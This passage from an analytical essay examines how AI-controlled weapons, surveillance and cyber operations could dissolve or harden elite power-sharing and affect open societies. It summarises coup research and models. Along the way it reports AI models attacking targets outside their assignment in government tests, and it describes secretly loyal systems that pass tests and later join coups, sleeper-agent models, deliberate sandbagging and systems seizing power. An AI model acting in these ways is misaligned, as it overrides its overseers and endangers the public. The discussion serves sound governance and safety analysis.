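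Cyber operations need few people, and AI systems may be closest to replacing those few. The evidence comes mostly from tests. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network with no active defenders. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The institute has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that in 29.2 percent of runs the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

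Rulers also need systems that follow instructions. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

Producers are the hardest group to do without, at least for a ruler whose revenue comes from trade rather than mines, like the general in the earlier example who could not afford to dismiss parliament. AI would weaken the check that producers place on such a ruler only if machines generated a large share of national income with few workers, which they do not yet do. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers.

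Even automated weapons need people willing to make them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two of the Ukrainian firms that make AI-guided drones, used to sell cameras that throw treats to pets. He moved into weapons after Russia invaded, and he could presumably have kept selling pet cameras if he had disliked the cause.

### Martial law with the machines of 2026

The table compares four things that Yoon's plan required with the nearest substitute that existed by late 2026.

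| Task | Nearest machine substitute | Evidence | What would still need people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the 14 people on the list | Facial recognition and phone tracking | Police use | Arresting and holding them |
| Keep lawmakers from voting | Armed drones at the entrances | Battlefield use only | Removing people alive, guarding the doors |
| Copy the election servers | AI systems that break into networks | Mostly tests | Reaching machines that are not online |
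| Justify the orders | Language models that draft decrees | Everyday office use | Convincing officers and judges |

The machines of 2026 would probably have helped Yoon find his targets faster, but his plan depended more on clearing the Assembly. He would have had much the same trouble there, because commanders had to get through a crowd and remove elected politicians in front of television cameras. Drones could have closed the entrances only if he had been ready to kill people there, and someone would still have had to launch them.

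### Who controls the systems, and who can refuse

Governments and their armed forces own most of the systems described here, but a few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, develop the most capable general models. Simple autonomous weapons are much easier to obtain. Investigators found that two of the drones from the Zaporizhzhia attack contained a small Nvidia computer that sells from $249 and is popular with students. No treaty specifically covers weapons that choose their own targets. The 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were due to discuss in November 2026 whether to negotiate one.

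A company that supplies a model can still try to limit its use, as Anthropic did in 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which would do the work of human watchers and soldiers. Claude was already part of classified military systems. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera, American forces reportedly used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

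On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. A federal judge in California rejected one of the bans in August. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she found it to be unconstitutional retaliation against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other ban by two to one.

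The Pentagon argued that soldiers could die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation, and the appeals court found this fear reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included an occasion when Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The court did not require any sign that Anthropic meant harm, because it was enough that the model might be unreliable.

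The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

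Colonel Cho judged a single order on the night he received it, whereas an AI developer sets limits on its model's use in advance, through contracts and training, and they apply wherever the customer uses the model. That gives one company more influence than any officer in Seoul had. But a government has time to replace a supplier, and Yoon had no time to replace his officers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire, and the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies.

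## Would AI-controlled force dissolve elite bargains or harden them?

AI-controlled force would probably dissolve an elite bargain if one faction controlled it, and could harden the bargain if several did. If it became cheap enough for almost anyone to own, large bargains would probably break into smaller, less stable ones. AI-controlled force here means the use of weapons, policing, surveillance and cyber operations by AI systems acting on their controllers' orders, with few people in between. These conclusions concern more capable systems than those in use in 2026, which could not have cleared South Korea's National Assembly for President Yoon.

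Researchers have published arguments about AI-enabled coups, institutions that AI could preserve for a very long time, and what happens when dangerous AI spreads widely. None of the works discussed here sets out to explain how armed elites share rents, so the links to North, Wallis and Weingast's framework and all the calculations about the two neighbours are this reference's own inferences.

### How machines change the case for fighting

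In the story of the two neighbours, peace is worth 100 to each man, and fighting is worth

pW/(1 − d(1 − q)) − c.

Here p is the attacker's chance of winning and q is the yearly chance that a new rival ends the winner's rule. As before, the winner's income W is 18, the discount factor d is 0.9 and the war's cost c is 10.

An attack is worthwhile only if the attacker is likely both to win and to stay in power afterwards. Better weapons alone are not enough, since even a certain victory is worth only about 54 if new rivals remain as likely as before (q = 0.2). Fighting at even odds is worth only 80, even with no risk of new rivals. The table shows how much of that risk an attacker can accept.

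| Chance of winning | Attacking pays if the yearly chance of a new rival is below |
|---|---|
| 61% | 0% |
| 70% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 7.1% |

These limits are low. Someone who would face a 10% chance each year of losing power after winning should not attack, even if he is certain to win.

Machines could bring the risk below these limits, because many new rivals come from the winner's own side, like the regime insiders who removed 205 of the 303 dictators in Svolik's count. If machines that never plot replaced those insiders and no other danger changed, a yearly risk of 20 percent would fall to about 6.5 percent. A certain victory would then be worth about 104 instead of 54, slightly more than peace. This is only a rough illustration, because Svolik counted how dictators fell, not how likely each was to fall in a given year. It suggests that the loyalty of automated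 armies may threaten elite bargains more than their firepower does.

Two sides of unequal strength can still both gain from a deal. If one side has a 90 percent chance of winning and no new rivals can arise, fighting is worth 152 to the stronger side and 8 to the weaker. Peace is worth 200 in total, so both would do better if the stronger side took 160 and the weaker took 40.

The weaker side's share has to shrink as the gap in strength widens. If the stronger side is certain to win, fighting is worth 170 to it, so it will leave the weaker side at most 30 of the 200. It leaves that much only because a war would cost it 10 and damage the land. If it could take over the weaker side's machines by hacking them, at no cost and without damage, fighting would be worth the full 200 and it would have no reason to leave anything.

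The weaker side also has to believe that the deal will last. While the odds stay at 90 percent, the stronger side has no reason to break the deal, because it gets 160 by keeping it and only 152 by breaking it. But its machines may be better next year, and nobody could then make it keep paying 40. Powell described this commitment problem, and AI could make it worse by shifting power faster.

### How one faction could gain control

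Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues in detail that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The paper accepts that today's systems are far from this and that experts disagree about when, or whether, such systems will arrive. It considers heads of state, military officials and AI company leaders the most likely plotters.

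Like Sharp's, the argument starts from a ruler's dependence on people who can refuse. A leader could end this dependence by replacing them with AI systems that obey only him. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since other people will press for systems that follow the law. But leaders have respectable reasons to ask for obedience. For example, a president is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and a war may leave little time for checks.

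It is also hard to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, and some would carry out an illegal order. Such a system might have let Yoon's helicopters through once he insisted the flight was legal, whereas Colonel Kim kept refusing.

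A plotter could also hide a system's loyalty. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with AI systems that obey him. He could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Eventually an army might buy weapons run by these systems that pass every test and later join a coup.

Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get the chance to act on it. Forethought says such deception is still basic and easy to detect, and that inserting it into a prominent system would take so much technical work that somebody would notice. It expects this protection to weaken once AI systems do the technical work themselves.

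Even without AI in the army, a few people might have systems far better than anyone else's. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, a sum few organisations can afford. If AI systems speed up AI research, the leading company could pull further ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects for security reasons. Within a company, executives could exempt themselves from restrictions that bind their staff.

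Forethought estimates that one company could run between 1 and 10 billion AI copies, doing the work of 5 to 50 billion people, but only if AI systems match the human brain's efficiency by 2030. As evidence that the field was already concentrated, it notes that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had topped GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, by April 2025. That shows that few companies had led the field, but not that they could keep others far behind.

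Obedient AI systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access to advanced AI each make the others easier to achieve. A company head with obedient systems can use them to create systems with hidden loyalties, and a president with sole access to a highly capable AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal robots into the army. A secretly loyal system could also deliberately perform badly for anyone else.

Forethought describes several ways to turn these advantages into a coup:

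- A leader orders military systems that already obey him to seize power.
- Someone outside the chain of command activates a hidden loyalty.
- A group with exceptional hacking ability takes over some of the army's machines and disables others.
- A company or official secretly builds a new force in automated factories, with no human workers who might report it.

A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. AI could also help conventional coups. In one scenario, plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers use and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has already won wide support.

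Forethought's scenarios show how such a coup could happen but not how likely it is. Their most uncertain claim is that one group's systems could beat everyone else's defences and security checks. If other companies had similar systems, they could use them to look for hidden loyalties and fix weaknesses.

### What the coalition loses

If one faction could defeat the others and stay in power without their help, it would gain nothing by sharing rents with them. It could stop paying the generals and the bishops, and the bargain would dissolve. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that a new ruler could replace even his closest supporters with AI systems.

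His supporters can work this out too. Suppose a plotter offers a colonel 10 a year for life, which is worth 100 at the usual discount factor. If the plotter will no longer need him after the first year, the offer is worth only 10. The colonel should then demand most of his reward in advance or refuse, because the plotter, like Svolik's dictators, cannot make believable promises to his allies. A plot that still needs a dozen people is therefore harder to organise than one that needs none. It could still succeed if the helpers think they are following ordinary orders, as engineers might when they train a military system to obey the president.

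Other elites also have a reason to act first. Suppose two factions are evenly matched, no new rivals can arise, and one faction will become stronger next year. The declining faction can expect 80 from fighting now. Even if it gets all 20 this year, it should attack if its chance of winning will fall from 50 percent to below about 20 percent. Forethought expects that one project's AI could soon do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in ten years. If that is even partly right, power could shift fast enough to cause a war before anyone has an automated army.

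Secrecy would not reliably prevent such a war, because suspicion alone can be enough to start one. Suppose an evenly matched faction thinks there is a chance s that its rival is secretly building a force that will take everything next year. If the faction waits, it can expect 100 when the suspicion is wrong and only this year's 10 when it is right, or 100 − 90s on average. It should attack once s exceeds about 22 percent. Each side would therefore have to convince the other that it was not building such a force, which is harder when the factories have no workers who could talk.

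Hidden strength also prevents the peaceful adjustment that natural states rely on. A lord who hires more soldiers can show them to his allies and ask for a larger share. A company head whose systems are secretly loyal to him can't do this, because the army would remove the systems as soon as it found out. If his real chance of winning were 90 percent but the coalition paid him as if it were 50, he would receive 100 but could get 152 by fighting.

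### Systems that don't obey

The plan fails if the machines refuse. Making AI systems obey is still an unsolved problem, even for a company that is trying to, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Forethought accepts that plotters might unknowingly use systems with goals of their own, and thinks that such a coup could succeed until the systems took power for themselves. In the formula, such systems are a new rival that the winner brought with him, so a plotter who takes the danger seriously should not assume that q is zero.

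But an unreliable system helps a plotter in one respect. In the earlier example, an order that needed ten people was far more likely to succeed if they all obeyed or refused together than if each decided alone, and copies of one model would probably act together. A plotter can also rehearse his orders with a model in private, which he could never do with ten colonels, although a model that hides its goals might obey in rehearsal and then refuse the real order.

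### Would a sole ruler take everything?

A faction that no longer needs the coalition might still have reasons to leave people alone. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) imagines an AI system that is far stronger than any human, places no value on human welfare and wants zinc that people own so it can make paperclips. He argues that even this system would often refrain from plunder. His model is about a machine facing humanity, not a human ruler facing other elites, but the incentives apply to both.

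If people can move to the territory of a rival system, the local one will take less in order to keep them. If they cannot leave, it can steal everything or tax them. Stealing brings S in the first year and only s in each later year, because people who have lost everything stop producing a surplus. Taxing brings T every year. With a discount factor δ, taxing is better when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 20, T is 10 and s is 2, for example, taxing is better when δ is at least 10/18, or about 0.56. Thompson acknowledges that this is a new form of Olson's stationary bandit.

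The same condition applies to a human ruler, but if he has a yearly chance q of losing power, he discounts the future more heavily, by d(1 − q) instead of d. With the usual d of 0.9, he should tax if q is 20 percent (0.72) and plunder if q is 50 percent (0.45). A loyal automated army lowers q, so although it encourages him to attack his rivals, it also gives him more reason to spare the people who pay his taxes.

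That protects producers better than it protects the old elite. A merchant or factory owner still brings in revenue after the coup, but a general who was paid to stay peaceful brings in nothing once machines can defeat him. The same is true of a party boss whose value lay in his followers. The new ruler could stop paying both men without reducing output. Thompson's argument therefore gives most members of a dominant coalition little reason to expect their bargain to survive.

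Even producers are safe only while their work is worth having. Thompson argues that a superior system would still want human output because its own time would be better spent on harder tasks. This argument from comparative advantage shows that trade can be worth something, but not that people's work would be worth more than the land and energy they use. Thompson also considers a system that needs nothing from people. He says that it would have little reason to steal but might harm them as a side effect of its projects, and that they might pay it to stop. It is unclear what they could offer such a system.

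Thompson expects a ruler who enslaves people to provide food, healthcare and education whenever these raise output. American slaveholders used whips as well as food to raise their slaves' output. So an interest in people's output may prevent extermination, but it does not prevent cruelty. Thompson claims only that the worst outcome requires people who cannot leave and a ruler who cares little about the future and whom nobody can punish.

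### Several factions with loyal machines

Suppose instead that an army command, a presidential guard and two large companies each control some automated forces, and none can be confident of defeating the others. Each still has something to lose by fighting, so they still have a reason to share rents. Their bargain could in several respects be harder to break than one that relies on human soldiers.

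Outsiders would find it much harder to force a change. The crowds in Seoul and Dhaka won because soldiers held back, but a crowd could not persuade machines that carry out any order. Forethought adds that strikes may lose their effect once machines do the strikers' work. On Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a coalition that feared neither crowds nor strikes would have little reason to offer outsiders the vote.

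Ordinary clients would also lose their patrons' protection. If a duke's standing depended on how many drones he owned instead of how many people he could mobilise, he would need his peasants only for their crops.

Each faction would have fewer followers to pay, which would raise both the value of peace and the prize for winning a war. Suppose that each neighbour keeps only 4 of his yearly 10 after paying his soldiers. Peace is then worth 40 to him, and if no new rivals can arise, attacking is worthwhile when his chance of winning exceeds 69 percent. If machines let him keep 9 out of 10, peace is worth 90, but the larger prize lowers the threshold to 62 percent. If machines also halved the cost of the war, the threshold would fall to 59 percent. Cheaper followers make the coalition richer and stronger against outsiders, but they can make its members more dangerous to one another.

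Competition between rival factions could limit what each takes from outsiders if people were free to move between them, as in Thompson's case of competing systems. But the factions keep the peace by recognising each other's control of the people on each side, and if they also agree to return anyone who flees, that competition ends. Thompson lists collusion between powerful systems as one reason people might have no way out, and a stable elite bargain could easily include such collusion.

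### Can factions see one another's strength?

Wars can start because one side misjudges the other, so better information should help the factions keep the peace. AI could provide it by counting vehicles in satellite images, tracing purchases of parts or reading intercepted messages. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by the economist Samuel Hammond, describes AI as a microscope that makes the world much less opaque. With a good enough estimate of a rival's strength, a faction that had underrated it could make an acceptable offer before fighting began.

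However, the most important part of an automated force, its software, may be the hardest to observe. Two fleets of identical drones can differ greatly in effectiveness if one runs better software, and nobody can see that from above. A faction that knows of a weakness in its rival's machines can't prove it without revealing the weakness, which the rival would then fix. In April 2025, Forethought also noted that nothing required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and that models might deliberately do badly on tests.

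AI may therefore make factories and armies easier to observe while the software that decides battles stays hidden. Whether this makes misjudgement more or less common depends on how much of a force's strength comes from its software, which nobody has yet measured. Factions might reduce the risk of misjudgement by exercising together or inspecting each other's systems, but an inspector who learns enough to judge a system may also learn how to break into it.

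### Machines that enforce promises

AI might also supply what a natural state's coalition lacks, a higher authority that can enforce its members' agreements. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly. They also argue that institutions built on such AI could, with high probability, pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not predict that anyone will do this. They say lock-in would be possible for a wide variety of values, so a bargain among a few elites could be preserved just as well as a good constitution.

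This reference infers from their argument that armed factions could build such an institution together, giving it the terms of their bargain and enough force to punish whoever broke them. The enforcer would not need to be stronger than every faction. If one side is certain to beat the other and no new rivals can arise, an enforcer that would stop the stronger side's attack 39 percent of the time is enough to protect an equal split, because it keeps that side's chance of winning below 61 percent. To protect a split of 160 to 40 in that side's favor, it would need to stop the attack only about 6 percent of the time.

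Such an enforcer could also make promises about the future believable. A faction that is growing stronger could agree to limits that would still bind it later, so the declining faction would have less reason to attack now. Succession would be less dangerous too, because the institution would outlast the people who set it up.

The hard part is creating the enforcer. Each faction would fear that another had given it a hidden loyalty, and a faction that succeeded in this would secretly control the whole arrangement's force. The factions would also need to agree on the design before any of them became strong enough to refuse. If the enforcer were much stronger than all of them, it would become the dominant power, and they would depend entirely on having specified its goals correctly. A small mistake would matter more because nobody could later change the enforcer.

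Perfect enforcement could also be too rigid. Natural states last partly because their elites can renegotiate their shares, and an institution that preserved the original shares exactly would prevent this. It could include rules for changing the shares, but its founders would have to foresee which changes would matter. If such an institution worked, the bargain would be far harder to break than any in history, and the people it excluded would have no succession crisis or split in the army to exploit.

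Finnveden and colleagues wrote about goals in general, so their reasoning also applies to a single ruler. Forethought draws that conclusion, warning that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup might stay in power indefinitely. Lasting AI institutions would therefore preserve whatever arrangement existed when they were built, whether one faction's rule or a bargain among several.

### Force that almost anyone can own

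Hammond's essays consider what happens if powerful AI spreads quickly and nobody can monopolize it. He compares it to cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Each person gains by using them whatever other people do, so a voluntary agreement not to use them would fail. People would have to change their idea of privacy, build better walls, or have the government police the glasses' use.

A few people with dangerous abilities can cause great harm. Hammond's example is the attacks of September 2001, in which 19 men killed nearly 3,000 people and changed airport security for everyone. He thinks governments overreacted, but he expects AI to create similar risks in far more places. He argues that if offensive abilities spread faster than defences, liberal democracies could end up with either an AI surveillance state or state collapse. He calls these risks a reason to speed up defensive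 AI and does not want to pause AI development.

In the second essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond explains this choice with an argument from Hobbes that the more harm individuals can do to one another, the more likely a society is to have either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. He adds Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. He expects AI to weaken liberal governments and push them out of the corridor, because constitutional rights limit how they can use it and private organisations adopt it faster.

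Hammond also gives a reason to expect the opposite. He cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that railways and telegraphs helped the American federal bureaucracy grow between 1817 and 1905 by making distant officials easier to monitor. AI makes monitoring much easier still, so a government willing to use it fully could become stronger.

The third essay, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, sets out Hammond's scenario for an America whose government hardly adapts. By the late 2030s, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and run private surveillance networks. In the 2040s, cities operate like companies and search vehicles at their borders, while people outside them risk attack by roving militias. Abroad, strong states use AI to conquer neighbours whose governments have failed. Hammond offered this in 2023 as informed speculation to help with planning,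 and most of the years it describes are still to come.

The framework suggests that a large elite bargain would struggle in such a world because new armed groups would threaten even elites who kept the peace. If a newcomer had a 50 percent chance each year of ending the arrangement, peace would be worth only 10/0.55, or about 18, to each neighbour instead of 100. A neighbour who could seize 19 today by robbing the merchants he was supposed to protect would gain from doing so, even if that ended the bargain for good.

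The coalition might also have too many groups to pay. If fifty small groups could each gain the equivalent of 0.5 a year by raiding, buying them all off would take 25 a year, more than the 20 that the coalition's members share.

Van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel's model of coalitions and warlords gives another way to estimate the effect. In the earlier example, with α at 0.5 and the coalition's fighting advantage θ at 2, half of the violence specialists joined the coalition and the armed groups took 67 percent of production. If cheap weapons removed the advantage (θ = 1), only 20 percent would join and the armed groups would take 83 percent. If AI instead helped the coalition cooperate and raised θ to 4, 80 percent would join and the armed groups would take 56 percent. The result therefore depends on whether the technology helps organised elites or scattered fighters more.

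Small bargains would probably survive where large ones failed. The private cities Hammond describes keep outsiders out and sell security to those they admit, and he expects more jobs to depend on patronage. He calls the result quasi-medieval. In North, Wallis and Weingast's terms, it looks like many fragile natural states, each of which limits violence by reserving privileges for its members.

### Would cheap force stay widespread?

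Rulers have a reason to restrict AI before dangerous abilities spread. In his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond expects governments to clamp down once they see AI as a threat to their authority. He points out that China's leaders tightened their online controls after watching the internet-assisted uprisings in Egypt and Tunisia. In 2023 Chinese regulators also proposed checking the identity of people who used systems like ChatGPT. If enough governments restricted AI in time, force would stay in the hands of a few.

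AI-controlled force would be more dangerous in many hands if the systems were unreliable. Hammond assumed that the most powerful models would be easy to control, though he also imagined less capable ones leaking onto the internet and infecting computers. A company can withdraw a model that disobeys, but not after millions of people have copied it.

The state might not know whom to bargain with either. The same series that describes AI as making the world less opaque also predicts that society will feel "infinitely less legible". Both could be true, because cameras can identify a face in a crowd more easily than officials can work out who controls a network of AI systems. A coalition can buy peace from a faction only if it knows the faction exists and what would satisfy it.

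Thompson's last case resembles this world, since it has many powerful systems with weak claims on the same people. A raider that may never return has no reason to leave anything behind, so people protect themselves by producing only what they need to live. Thompson argues that a patient raider would then pay in advance for goods not yet produced, because it cannot steal them. If ignoring people is worth 6 to the raider and buying from them is worth 10, it will pay when it values the later goods at 60% or more of what they would be worth today.

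This would prevent complete plunder, but it could leave most people as poor as the peasants in Adam Smith's account of medieval Europe. Payment in advance also requires the raider to trust the producers and to be sure nobody else will take the goods first, which is doubtful when there are many raiders. People who could move to a well-defended city would do better than those who could not.

Cheap weapons also make it easier to destroy than to govern. A few people with drones can close an airport, but they can't collect taxes from a region or protect it from the next group. Groups that can do both would tend to absorb or conquer the others. Hammond himself thinks that, without dramatic technological change, a patchwork of competing jurisdictions would soon return to centralised government, and he compares this to the way Europe's small kingdoms merged into nation-states. The spread of force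 among many groups may therefore be temporary, after which a society would again have one dominant faction or a few large ones sharing rents.

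## Can a society become or stay open once force is automated?

An open access order could probably survive the automation of force if its courts and parliament kept control of the machines and its government still needed the support of most people. A natural state would find it much harder to become open. Automation weakens the pressures that once led elites to accept the doorstep conditions, which are rule of law for elites, organisations that outlive their members, and consolidated control of the military. Both claims assume AI systems more capable than those of 2026.

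### Can courts bind whoever commands the machines?

Courts have no soldiers and rely on officials and police officers to carry out their rulings. Their rulings also bind a president because people who help him break the law may go to prison. Some of Yoon's officers probably stalled partly because they feared prison, but that threat does not deter a machine. A court can still threaten to punish the people who command the machines, but this is unlikely to deter a president whose machines guard the courtroom.

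Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the discretion of soldiers and officials is one of the main things that tie a state to its people. They say governments have strong reasons to remove that discretion, since AI systems that work as intended don't take bribes, build their own following or object on grounds of conscience. They also expect AI to help write and interpret laws, which could become too complicated for people to understand without help. A merchant suing the government might then need an AI adviser to understand his own case, and the government might control that adviser.

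Automation could also make rules more impersonal. Officials in a natural state favour their friends, while software gives the same answer to the same application regardless of who sends it. But whoever controls the software can add an exception for his allies without any clerk needing to know.

The ability to enforce every rule brings a different danger, selective prosecution. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall a version of its self-driving software that rolled slowly through empty junctions, as human drivers often do. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the case to show that machines can enforce rules that lawmakers never expected anyone to enforce fully. If nearly everybody has broken some rule and the ruler can see every violation, he can prosecute only his opponents. Whether a law was enforced against someone would then depend on his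 relationship with the ruler, even if the law was formally the same for everyone.

### What can independent organisations still refuse?

Parliaments and merchants have restrained armies by refusing to pay for them. The general in the earlier example needed 10 a year for his troops but could seize only 4 from a country that lived on trade, so he needed parliament's consent. If machines cut his costs to 3, he can cover them with what he seizes and no longer needs that consent.

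The leverage would then have to come from whatever the machines need, such as chips, electricity and maintenance. A few companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips, and most rulers could not replace these suppliers. But refusing to sell chips works more slowly than withholding soldiers' pay. Unpaid soldiers may mutiny within months, while a ruler who loses a fifth of his automated force each year and cannot replace it still has 80 percent after one year and 51 percent after three. Most countries also import their chips, so foreign companies and governments would hold this leverage rather than the country's own parliament.

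Cutting the electricity works faster, since a data centre stops soon after its backup fuel runs out. But a ruler can post machines at the power stations, and small weapons don't need a data centre. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia, for example, carried their own computers. Technicians could refuse to repair the machines, but a ruler would need far fewer loyal technicians than loyal soldiers.

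The company that supplies the software might have the strongest hold over the machines, if it could stop them remotely. That would check a president planning a coup, but it would also give the company power over a lawful government, which is why the Pentagon objected to depending on a model that might stop following instructions.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect a few players to control these inputs: the AI companies, the states where they are based, and the makers of chips, robots and electricity. Such companies are rich and outlive their members, so they seem to meet the second doorstep condition. But a handful of firms that each control something the army needs look more like a dominant coalition than the many merchants and lenders who could check a European king. They could bargain with the ruler for privileges and leave everyone else out.

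Drago and Laine also cite a historical precedent from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became less unequal. AI-controlled force resembles bronze if it depends on the largest models and data centres, and iron if cheap drones work nearly as well.

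A legislature's control over military spending could survive in another form. The American constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, but that limit matters less once the army has bought machines that cost little to run. A parliament could insist on weapons whose software expires every year unless members vote to renew it, much as the English parliament renewed the law on military discipline. This check would depend on the security of the software lock, which a ruler with good engineers might remove and a foreign enemy might try to trigger.

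### The intelligence curse

A government that controls its army lawfully may still lose its reasons for keeping access open, such as its need for broad economic and social support. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. If AI did most of the work, they say, the money would come from AI companies, and schools, courts and welfare would no longer pay for themselves. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse governments and poorer people than their wealth would suggest.

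Revenue from AI companies could make it profitable for a government's leaders to close access. Suppose a government collects 100 a year from people's work, and closing access would cut this by a quarter because firms would leave and people would invest less. If its leaders could gain 10 by selling privileges to their friends, they would do better to keep access open. If 80 of the 100 came from AI companies whose output didn't depend on open access, closing it would cost only 5, so the leaders would gain. The argument depends on whether AI companies need open competition to stay productive. If closing access also cut their payments by a quarter, the government would lose 25, as before.

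Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold when a rich country's revenue comes to look more like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. But Norway is one of the world's most successful democracies, so the share alone is a poor guide to whether the curse has taken hold.

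Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much welfare can vary between autocracies with similar resource income. According to research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, cited in the essays, both earned slightly more than $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman the child death rate fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the infant death rate fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in such states to rulers' fear of revolt, and Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion.

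Drago and Laine doubt that the same fear would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, because he could detect nearly every threat early and use drones against an uprising. He could also withdraw the welfare once he felt safe. Acemoglu and Robinson saw the same commitment problem in temporary payments, but here the poor might never get another chance to revolt.

Norway avoided the resource curse because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those that were already fairly democratic did not suffer. This is the best evidence that a society might stay open even if it could no longer become open. But it is incomplete, because most Norwegians still have jobs outside the oil industry and pay taxes on what they earn, and nobody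 has seen a democracy in which most people's work was worth little.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about society as a whole, without assuming a plotter or a disobedient AI system. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work and thought to function. If AI removes that need, the deliberate controls weaken too. For example, workers who earn less have less to spend.

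Each step in handing decisions to AI could look sensible, because a company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that does not, and a government that keeps human officials falls behind its rivals. Politicians might still win real elections while relying on AI systems to draft, explain and carry out laws. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay comfortable but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when they can no longer meet their basic needs.

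Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem to the state, because people would depend on the government for their income and lose their economic leverage over it. This objection is strong where a ruler can cut off payments to his opponents and weaker where courts protect the payments as a right. But those courts would have to be able to enforce their rulings against whoever controls the automated force.

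*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. A war, a financial crisis or a political backlash could interrupt that progress, and voters might act while they still have power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people can respond but think that any country that holds back AI may lose out to others that do not. They also say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the loss of influence.

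### How much did democracy depend on soldiers and workers?

Both arguments assume that people gained political rights because rulers needed them. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why democracies arose and lasted, and found three main reasons for elites to share power:

- Economic growth often reduced inequality and made wealth easier to move abroad. Elites then had less to fear from voters who wanted to tax them.
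- Governments needed recruits and taxes for their wars, and most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars.
- Employers came to need educated workers, who could bargain for more.

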